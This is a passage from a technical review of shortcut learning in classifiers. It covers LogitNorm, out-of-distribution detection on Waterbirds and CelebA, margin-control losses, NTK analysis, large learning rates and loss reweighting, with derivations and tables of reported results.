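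log(1 + e^(-√2/τ)) for a correct prediction, and log(1 + e^(√2/τ)) for an error.

With τ = 1, the loss is 0.22 on each correctly classified example and 1.63 on each misclassified one. The total loss therefore depends only on the number of training errors, and every separator that classifies the training set correctly has the same loss. In the private-coordinate example with 20 exceptions, this includes both the stable separator and the one that relies on the shortcut. Cross-entropy favors the shortcut separator because it has a larger margin. LogitNorm removes that preference but does not create one for the stable feature.

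Gradient descent could not even train this model, since the gradient is zero wherever the gap is nonzero. Real two-class networks escape the problem because their logits need not be opposite. Write them as h + g/2 and h - g/2, where h is their average. Softmax ignores h, but the normalized gap is

√2 g / (τ√(g² + 4h²)).

With logit normalization, training can lower the loss on a correctly classified example by increasing the gap between the logits relative to their average. The loss reaches its minimum when this average is zero on every training example and all the predictions are correct. A separator that relies on the shortcut can meet both conditions, so the choice between features depends on the path training takes.

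That path can start exactly as it does with cross-entropy. If the gaps start at zero and h is the same nonzero constant for every input, the normalized gap is proportional to g while the gaps are small. The shortcut in the four-point dataset therefore gets the same 80-fold head start.

Later, the two losses behave very differently. The table shows how strongly an example affects its own gap, with τ = 1 and h fixed at 1.

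| Margin | Pull with cross-entropy | Pull with LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| -10 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| -4 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

With cross-entropy, an example with margin -4 produces a gradient twice as large as one on the decision boundary. With LogitNorm, its gradient is only about a seventh as large, because its normalized logits point almost exactly away from the target and a small turn in any direction barely reduces the error. Misclassified minority examples push the shortcut's weight down, so LogitNorm could slow that correction in a two-class problem. This calculation is for a simplified case in which h cannot adapt. The problem is less severe with ten classes, because raising the true class's logit still turns the logit vector noticeably toward the target.

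### Unfamiliar images with a familiar background

A low norm could still flag an input unlike anything in the training set. But a waterbird on land contains a bird and a background that both appear in the training set, and only the combination is rare. Even a landscape with no bird contains a feature the classifier has learned to use.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that the logits for the bird alone and the background alone added up to approximately the logits for the full Waterbirds image. In the private-coordinate example, which is additive by construction, an empty landscape would keep the shortcut's contribution of 0.78. A new minority image has margin -0.57, so the classifier would be more confident about the empty landscape than about the minority bird. Any confidence threshold that rejected the landscape would also reject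 the bird.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied such images in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, a year before LogitNorm appeared. They call an input "spurious OOD" if it contains the shortcut but none of the features that define the classes. For Waterbirds, they used scenes of land and water without birds. They trained ResNet-18 networks at three levels of correlation between bird and background and used the energy score for detection, again with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

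| Share of birds on their usual background | Empty landscapes wrongly accepted | Unrelated images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The rates for empty landscapes varied by 12 to 13 percentage points between runs, so the averages make the increase look more certain than it is. Reliance on the background also can't be the only cause, because the networks accepted most of the landscapes even when the background carried no information about the label. But the background did influence the predicted labels. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds.

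Detection methods that examine the network's features rather than its logits solved only the easier problem of rejecting unrelated images. At the 70% correlation, a method that measures distance to each class's typical features accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images but 69.4% of the empty landscapes. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize gray hair and most gray-haired people were men, the same method accepted 2.3% of the unrelated images and 78.8% of photographs of bald men.

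Ming and colleagues also prove that if a classifier gives any weight to the background, some input without a class feature can receive any chosen level of confidence. In their model, with equally common classes, its probability of class +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(-2βs)),

where s is the strength of the background signal and β is positive. With β = 1, a signal of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. The theorem establishes that such inputs exist but not how common they are. If the classifier used only the class features, the probability would be one half whatever the background.

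### Direct tests of LogitNorm

*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) tested LogitNorm on both kinds of unfamiliar image. The false-alarm rate in this table is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | False alarms, cross-entropy | False alarms, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
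|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Empty landscapes | 60.4% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 73.9% |
| Waterbirds | Conventional collections | 50.9% | 57.2% | 79.8% | 77.1% |
| CelebA (gray hair) | Bald men | 56.0% | 100% | 82.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional collections | 29.9% | 14.0% | 91.1% | 96.5% |

LogitNorm halved the false alarms on CIFAR-10, much as in the 2022 experiments, but it did not help on either dataset with a shortcut. On empty landscapes, false alarms changed by no more than the variation between runs, while AUROC fell by several times that variation.

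The 100% on CelebA came with almost no change in AUROC. This could happen if more than 5% of the bald men shared the highest possible score, for example because their probabilities had rounded to 1. Catching 95% of them would then require flagging everyone. If so, the raw logits had become very large despite LogitNorm, which is possible because its loss doesn't penalize large logits.

The shortcut may not be the main reason for the poor results, because LogitNorm also did worse on conventional unfamiliar images when trained on Waterbirds. Other possible causes are the weak gradients of two-class problems and the difference in training procedure. Regmi trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch but fine-tuned pretrained ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, with τ = 1, which gave the best results there. A test with many classes and a controlled shortcut would separate these explanations.

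Temperature scaling changed the false-alarm rate on empty landscapes only from 60.41% to 60.37%. With two classes it can't change the ranking, so the difference probably comes from rounding. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends such tests to more datasets, including UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object act as shortcuts. Its main comparison covers methods applied to an already trained classifier, not training losses such as LogitNorm.

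Regmi's own method, ASCOOD, achieved far better detection by training the network on altered images. For Waterbirds, it alters the pixels that most influence the prediction, which destroys much of the bird but keeps the background. It then trains the network to give both classes equal probability on the altered image. False alarms fell to 11.4% on empty landscapes and 42.6% on bald men. The method also standardizes the features and uses a tuned detection score, so the altered images may not account for the whole gain. Better detection also doesn't prove that the network stopped relying on the background. The network could have learned to give both classes similar probabilities when there is no bird, and still classify by the background when there is one.

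All of these tests concern images that belong to neither class. No one seems to have published measurements of LogitNorm's accuracy or confidence on the minority groups of Waterbirds or CelebA, so its effect on shortcut errors remains untested. Penalties on the squared logits, which resemble the norm penalty that made detection worse, have raised worst-group accuracy in several experiments.

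## Training losses that change how much the model relies on the shortcut

In a simple two-class model, logit normalization gives the same loss to every classifier that fits the training set, whether it relies on the bird or the background. Puli and colleagues designed losses that distinguish between these classifiers by favoring those that give every training example the same margin.

### Why equal margins can rule out the shortcut

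In the four-point dataset, majority examples have margin a + u and minority examples have margin a - u, where a is the stable feature's contribution and u is the shortcut's. Without memorization, the two margins are equal only if u is zero. A model that can memorize the minority examples can also make the margins equal by raising the minority margins.

Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues applies to their linear task when the training set has more examples than dimensions. If a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin m, then with probability 1 its weight on the stable feature is m and all its other weights, including the one on the shortcut, are zero.

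The reason is a count of equations and unknowns. Let e_i be +1 if the shortcut agrees with the label in example i and -1 if it disagrees, and let n_i be the example's noise vector times its label. With noise weights v, the condition on example i is

(a - m) + e_i u + v·n_i = 0.

The d unknowns are a - m, u and the d - 2 noise weights. Each of the n training examples adds an equation, and none of the first d equations is redundant because the noise is random. When n is larger than d, the only solution sets every unknown to zero. This result requires at least one exception in the training set. Without one, e_i is always +1, and any split of m between the stable feature and the shortcut would satisfy the equations.

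### Four losses with a preferred margin

Cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows. Puli and colleagues propose alternatives, which they call margin control, that each fall until the margin reaches some value and then rise. Below, m is the margin, f is the model's output and ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(-m)) is the two-class cross-entropy.

- σ-damp replaces the margin with m(1 - σ(m/T)), where σ is the sigmoid function and T is a temperature. This damped margin peaks at 0.278T, when the raw margin is 1.278T. (Puli and colleagues' main text gives 0.278T as the raw margin, which appears to be a slip.)
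- σ-stitch uses ℓ(m) up to a target margin m₀ and ℓ(2m₀ - m) beyond it. With a target of 1, a margin of 3 costs as much as a margin of -1.
- The log penalty adds λ log(1 + f²) to the cross-entropy.
- The squared penalty adds λf². It is the same as spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*.

The table shows how strongly each loss raises (positive values) or lowers (negative values) an example's margin when T = 2, m₀ = 2 and λ = 0.1.

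| Margin | Cross-entropy | σ-damp | σ-stitch | Log penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -10 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| -4 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | -0.03 | -0.50 | -0.03 | -0.78 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | -0.01 | -1.00 | -0.02 | -2.00 |
| Margin with the lowest loss | none | 2.56 | 2 | 2.65 | 1.18 |

When a model relies on the shortcut, majority examples have large margins and minority examples have small or negative ones. All four losses then push the majority margins down and the minority margins up, and reducing the shortcut's weight does both. At a margin of -4, the squared penalty pushes the margin up almost twice as strongly as cross-entropy does, while logit normalization pushed it only about a twentieth as strongly as cross-entropy in the simplified calculation.

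These losses also limit the scale of the logits. At the squared penalty's optimal margin of 1.18, the true class has a probability of only 0.76, even if the label is certain.

Because the loss now has a minimum at finite weights, the shortcut's contribution can fade much faster. In the four-point dataset with B = 10, a 90% correlation and the squared penalty, that contribution shrinks tenfold about every 17 units of time near the minimum. Under cross-entropy, relative reliance on the shortcut falls only as 1/log t.

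Puli and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. On the linear task, test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 epochs of cross-entropy training, but margin control raised it to 100% or close to it within 5,000 epochs. Their two-layer network also reached 100% with margin control.

### A second derivation of the squared penalty

*Gradient Starvation* arrives at the squared penalty by a different route. For a very wide network, it rewrites training as an optimization over numbers α_i, one for each example. At the optimum, α_i is one minus the probability of the true class, which is also the strength of the example's pull under cross-entropy. With ordinary weight decay, the equation for each α_i contains the α values of other examples, and this coupling allows one feature to starve another. With a penalty of λ/2 times the squared output instead, the coupling cancels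 and leaves

dα_i/dt = η [log((1 - α_i)/α_i) - α_i/λ],

where η is the learning rate. Each α_i now changes independently of the others. The logarithm equals the example's margin at the optimum, so every example comes to rest where its margin is α_i/λ. That equation has one solution, and it is the same for every example. The derivation therefore leads to equal margins too, although *Gradient Starvation* presents the method as a way to decouple features.

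On the task with two interlocking curves, where longer training and the usual regularizers had failed, the squared penalty restored the curved boundary.

The two theories cover opposite cases. The coupling cancels only if the network can set its output on each training example independently, which takes at least as many weights as examples. Theorem 2 requires fewer weights than examples.

### When equal margins still permit the shortcut

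A model with enough weights to memorize the exceptions can give all training examples equal margins in many ways, some of which rely on the shortcut. The maximum-margin separator in the private-coordinate example with 20 exceptions relies on it, and gives every training example a margin of 1 but an unseen minority example a margin of -0.57.

Margin control would not correct the classifier's errors in this example. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on a linear model only adds multiples of training examples to the weights. It therefore finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example the preferred margin, and this vector has the same direction as the maximum-margin separator. With the squared penalty at λ = 0.1, training margins would stop at 1.18 and an unseen minority example would have margin -0.67. The classifier would assign the wrong class a probability of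 0.66 instead of near certainty.

Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are not unique in overparameterized models, so some other factor must determine which one training reaches. They used such models, with weight decay, in all their image and text experiments, so Theorem 2 doesn't predict the results.

### Results on image and text benchmarks

Puli and colleagues tested the four losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the model has to recognize toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions certain demographic groups. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT, a pretrained language model, on the comments.

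They compared the losses with two methods that first train an ordinary model and use its behavior to guess which group each example belongs to. Just Train Twice (JTT) then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains the second model to represent examples similarly if they share a label but appear to come from different groups.

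The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. For the first three columns of results, Puli and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. For the last three, they used accuracy averaged over the two classes, which doesn't require group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | CelebA, group labels | CivilComments, group labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, none | CivilComments, none |
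|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 | 75.2 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 | 81.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 67.8 | 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| Log penalty | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.4 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Squared penalty | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 |

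All four losses beat cross-entropy on every dataset in both settings. With group labels for tuning, they did about as well as the better two-stage method on CelebA and CivilComments, and better than both on Waterbirds. Without group labels, they beat both two-stage methods on all the datasets. Training was also faster. An epoch on CelebA took 20 minutes with margin control, 80 with JTT and 180 with CNC.

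Each method was run only twice, so some of these differences are uncertain. The standard deviation for cross-entropy on CelebA was 9.4 points, which means its two runs were at least 13 points apart. That gap is larger than the difference between cross-entropy and any of the four losses in that setting. The results on Waterbirds varied less.

The new losses also had more settings to tune. In each dataset, one class makes up more than 75% of the examples, and a single preferred margin could lead the model to fit that class first and overfit the rest. Puli and colleagues therefore tuned separate parameters for the two classes. For the squared penalty on images, this meant 12 combinations for each of the 8 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, so the method had up to 96 settings to choose from, compared with 8 for cross-entropy. But margin control was much less sensitive to learning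 rate and weight decay. On CelebA, all 8 combinations gave more than 70% worst-group accuracy with margin control, while only two gave more than 60% with cross-entropy.

The comparison may be unfair to CNC. Puli and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay for both of its stages, whereas in the original version the first model's settings were chosen to make that model rely heavily on the shortcut. They report that this is why their Waterbirds result for CNC differs from the published one.

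Margin control reduces reliance on the shortcut but probably doesn't remove it. On CelebA, σ-damp reached 79.4%, compared with 89% on groups of equal size.

The losses limit the model's confidence on training examples, so its errors on new examples should usually be less confident too. Puli and colleagues didn't test this on their benchmarks, where they measured accuracy but not the model's confidence in its remaining errors.

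### Shortcuts without margin maximization

Lim, Kim and Moon argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that maximizing the margin is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are output patterns that the network learns independently of one another, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

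They study linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Each eigenfunction corresponds to a direction in the input space. A direction has a larger eigenvalue when it lies close to the average position of a cluster that is large or far from the origin, so shortcut directions tend to have the largest eigenvalues. This explains why networks learn shortcuts early, but it doesn't explain why they continue to rely on them.

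For the end of training, Lim, Kim and Moon analyze squared error. If the cluster means are perpendicular, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k r_k / (s² + π_k r_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, r_k is the distance of its mean from the origin and s² is the average variance within clusters. With no variance, the weight is 1/r_k for every cluster, however small. With variance, larger clusters get more weight.

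For example, suppose the data form four clusters in four dimensions, with perpendicular means at distance 1 from the origin and a variance of 0.1. Two clusters hold 45% of the data each, and the other two hold 5% each. The weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones, and the classifier misclassifies about 2% of the points in the large clusters and 20% of those in the small ones. With equal weights, it would misclassify 5.7% of the points in each cluster.

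This result matters for margin control because squared error also favors equal margins. For labels of +1 and -1, (f - y)² equals (1 - margin)², which is smallest when every margin is 1. Lim, Kim and Moon also prove that as the squared penalty's strength λ goes to infinity, the direction of its solution approaches that of the squared-error solution. A strong penalty keeps outputs close to zero, where cross-entropy is nearly linear, so adding the squared penalty gives approximately a squared error with a smaller target margin.

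The result does not contradict Theorem 2, because the two rest on different assumptions about the data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the stable feature alone can give every example the same margin. No linear classifier can do this on the clustered data, so minimizing squared error produces a classifier that fits the most common examples best.

Adding noise to the stable feature in the four-point dataset connects the two cases. With squared error, unlimited data, a 90% correlation and noise of variance v, the stable feature contributes 0.36/(0.36 + v) to the average margin and the shortcut contributes 0.8v/(0.36 + v). Without noise, the contributions are 1 and 0. At v = 0.1 they are 0.78 and 0.17, and beyond v = 0.45 the shortcut contributes more. At v = 0.45, the stable feature alone would be wrong 6.8% of the time and the shortcut alone 10% of the time. Margin control therefore still works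 when the stable feature is slightly noisy, but when it is very noisy, the shortcut becomes useful for predicting the training distribution, and a preference for equal margins can't change that.

Lim, Kim and Moon's experiments with a pretrained ResNet-18 challenge the benchmark results more strongly. They trained it on Waterbirds and CelebA with cross-entropy, squared error and the squared penalty at λ = 0.1, then compared its predictions with the true labels and with "shortcut labels" that matched the majority prediction in each group. On Waterbirds, the predictions matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82% of the time under all three losses. On CelebA, the figures were about 95.3% and 95.1%.

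A difference of one percentage point matters here because the two sets of labels on Waterbirds differ only for waterbirds on land. The predictions match the shortcut labels more often than the true labels only if the network misclassifies more than half of that group. The squared penalty evidently left worst-group accuracy below 50%, whereas Puli and colleagues reported 80.5% with a penalty of the same strength.

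Differences in training procedure could explain much of this gap. Lim, Kim and Moon used a smaller network, one learning rate and a penalty without separate targets for the two classes, and they don't report choosing a stopping point by worst-group accuracy. Their results show that adding the penalty alone doesn't solve the problem on Waterbirds, but they don't show that a tuned version fails.

They also found that the starting weights matter. When trained with cross-entropy on pictures of cats and dogs whose color was correlated with the label, a ResNet-18 with random starting weights relied on color, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, relied more on the animals.

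### Two explanations for the benefit of large learning rates

Cross-entropy can give very different results depending on the learning rate and weight decay. In Puli and colleagues' CelebA experiments, a run with a larger learning rate and more weight decay beat another run by 20 points in worst-group accuracy. At its best epoch, the better run had an average loss of about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67 for the true class. Puli and colleagues suggest that large steps and strong weight decay make training unstable, which keeps margins from growing and so has an effect similar to margin control. Because the two runs differed in both settings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one.

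Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite explanation in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They argue that large learning rates help because they make logits grow quickly early in training, while the network still relies on the shortcut. The network then makes very confident errors on minority examples, and the gradients from these errors correct it.

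Suppose a network uses only the shortcut, with a margin of k on majority examples and -k on minority examples. As k grows, the loss on a minority example grows in proportion to k, while the loss on a majority example shrinks like e^(-k). Barsbey and colleagues prove that the ratio of minority to majority loss grows exponentially. The table shows the minority examples' share of the total loss when they make up 2.5% of the data.

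| Size of the margins, k | Minority share of the loss | Minority share of the pull on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

The minority examples come to dominate mainly because the majority examples stop pulling. The pull of a single minority example can never exceed 1.

This calculation may also explain why the learning rate matters. With a very small learning rate, a network that uses only the shortcut stops at a margin of ln(0.975/0.025), or about 3.7, where the gradients from the majority and minority examples cancel. A large learning rate can overshoot that margin, and the minority examples then push the shortcut's weight back down. Barsbey and colleagues argue that a small learning rate weakens this pressure, so the network can keep the shortcut while it memorizes the minority examples.

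They trained networks at many learning rates, in most cases until the networks classified every training image correctly. In Colored MNIST, the shortcut is a digit's color. In Double MNIST, it is a brighter digit next to the one that determines the label. MNIST-CIFAR pairs a digit, which is the shortcut, with a photograph of an object. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates on test data without the correlation between shortcut and label. For CelebA, it gives accuracy on the worst group instead. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

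| Dataset and network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The effect is large for the residual networks on the artificial datasets but much smaller for the fully connected network and on CelebA. Tuning other hyperparameters had similar effects. With a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, tuning the learning rate gave up to 92.2%, momentum 91.2%, batch size 90.3% and weight decay 89.7%. Combining a large learning rate with weight decay gave 94.3%.

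Several observations support the proposed mechanism. Accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. At a high learning rate, units that mostly responded to the shortcut early in training often stopped doing so, while units that mostly responded to the true class usually continued to. In one test on CIFAR-10, an ordinary dataset without an added shortcut, 1,000 steps at a high learning rate gave almost the full benefit even when the rate was low for the rest of training. These results suggest that large updates early in training are responsible, but Barsbey and colleagues didn't vary the confidence of the errors separately from the learning rate. They also prove that the shortcut part of an idealized network receives much larger gradients than the rest, but their definition assumes that the part using the true feature has already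 settled.

Barsbey and colleagues also question Puli and colleagues' evidence. If large learning rates equalize margins, they should bring the average losses of the majority and minority groups closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found the reverse. Between a low and a high learning rate, the majority loss divided by the minority loss fell from 0.0039 to 0.0034 on Colored MNIST and from 0.0095 to 0.0000074 on Double MNIST.

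Neither comparison of losses is conclusive, because a ratio of losses depends on the scale of the logits as well as their direction. If majority examples have margin 2 and minority examples have margin 1, the ratio of majority loss to minority loss is 0.41. Multiplying all logits by ten lowers it to 0.000045, although the relative margins are the same. The similar losses in Puli and colleagues' comparison could partly reflect small logits, and the tiny ratio on Double MNIST could partly reflect large ones. Comparing margins divided by the logit scale would be a better test.

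The two explanations could also apply at different times. Confident errors might weaken the shortcut early in training, and weight decay might limit the margins later. In that case, preventing large logits from the start could remove a useful correction, unless the loss produces large gradients on misclassified examples, as the squared penalty does.

### Giving minority examples more weight

According to Barsbey and colleagues, a large learning rate acts like a temporary increase in the weight of minority examples. If group labels are available, multiplying the loss on those examples by a constant increases their weight directly. But on separable data the effect fades as the margins grow, because under an exponential loss, weighting an example by q is equivalent to subtracting the constant log q from its margin.

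The effect of weighting may take a long time to fade. In Waterbirds, the shift of 4.1 that balances the two kinds of bird on land is still substantial when margins are around 10, so weighting can help if training stops there. JTT multiplies the loss of some examples by 4 to 100, depending on the dataset. Its results on CelebA fell from 75.2% to 53.3% when Puli and colleagues chose its settings and stopping point without group labels. This drop is consistent with the benefit depending on stopping at the right time, although other settings changed too.

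A polynomial-tailed loss makes the effect of weighting an example permanent. If the loss is 1/m for large margins m, an example with weight q contributes a gradient of size q/m² with respect to its margin, which equals 1/(m/√q)². The weight therefore divides the margin by √q instead of subtracting a constant from it, so its effect does not shrink as the margins grow. In the example from Nacson and colleagues with points (1, 0) and (0, 2), giving the second point weight q changes the limiting ratio of the model's two weights from the cube root of 2 to the cube root of 2/q. Under an exponential loss, the limit would be 2 for any q.

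The effect of weights can be permanent but may still be too small to fix the shortcut problem. In the private-coordinate example with 980 majority examples and 20 exceptions, the maximum-margin separator gives an unseen minority example a margin of -0.57 relative to the majority training margin. The loss 1/m without weights gives -0.74, so the polynomial tail alone makes the problem worse. Weights that balance the two groups raise the relative margin only to -0.56. It becomes positive only when the minority group has more than 13 times the total weight of the majority group, and it reaches 0.70 at 50 times.

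Another approach keeps the exponential tail but divides the outputs for minority examples by a constant D in the training loss. Puli and colleagues mention earlier methods that transform logits in related ways to handle imbalanced classes. Because D multiplies the margin that minority examples need, its effect persists as the logits grow. The maximum-margin problem now requires a margin of D on each minority example and 1 on each majority example. In the private-coordinate example with 20 exceptions, the shortcut's contribution becomes

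u = (1 - 2k(D - 1)/s²) / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/s²),

where, as before, k is the number of exceptions, s is the size of each private coordinate and B is the size of the shortcut.

| Required minority margin, D | Shortcut's contribution | Margin of an unseen minority example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | -0.57 |
| 2 | 0.68 | -0.36 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The larger requirement makes the exceptions harder to memorize, so using the shortcut less becomes the easier solution. At D = 8.5 the shortcut's contribution is zero. This approach is the opposite of margin control because it requires unequal margins in training to get more equal margins on new data. It works in this example, where equal training margins had no effect on the shortcut.

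The right value of D depends on how easily the model can memorize. In the four-point dataset, where memorization is impossible and D = 1 gives the right answer, D = 4 makes the stable feature contribute 2.5 and the shortcut -1.5. The classifier then uses the background in reverse, so a landbird on land is harder to classify than one on water. Choosing D well therefore requires group labels for both training and validation, while margin control needs no group labels for training.
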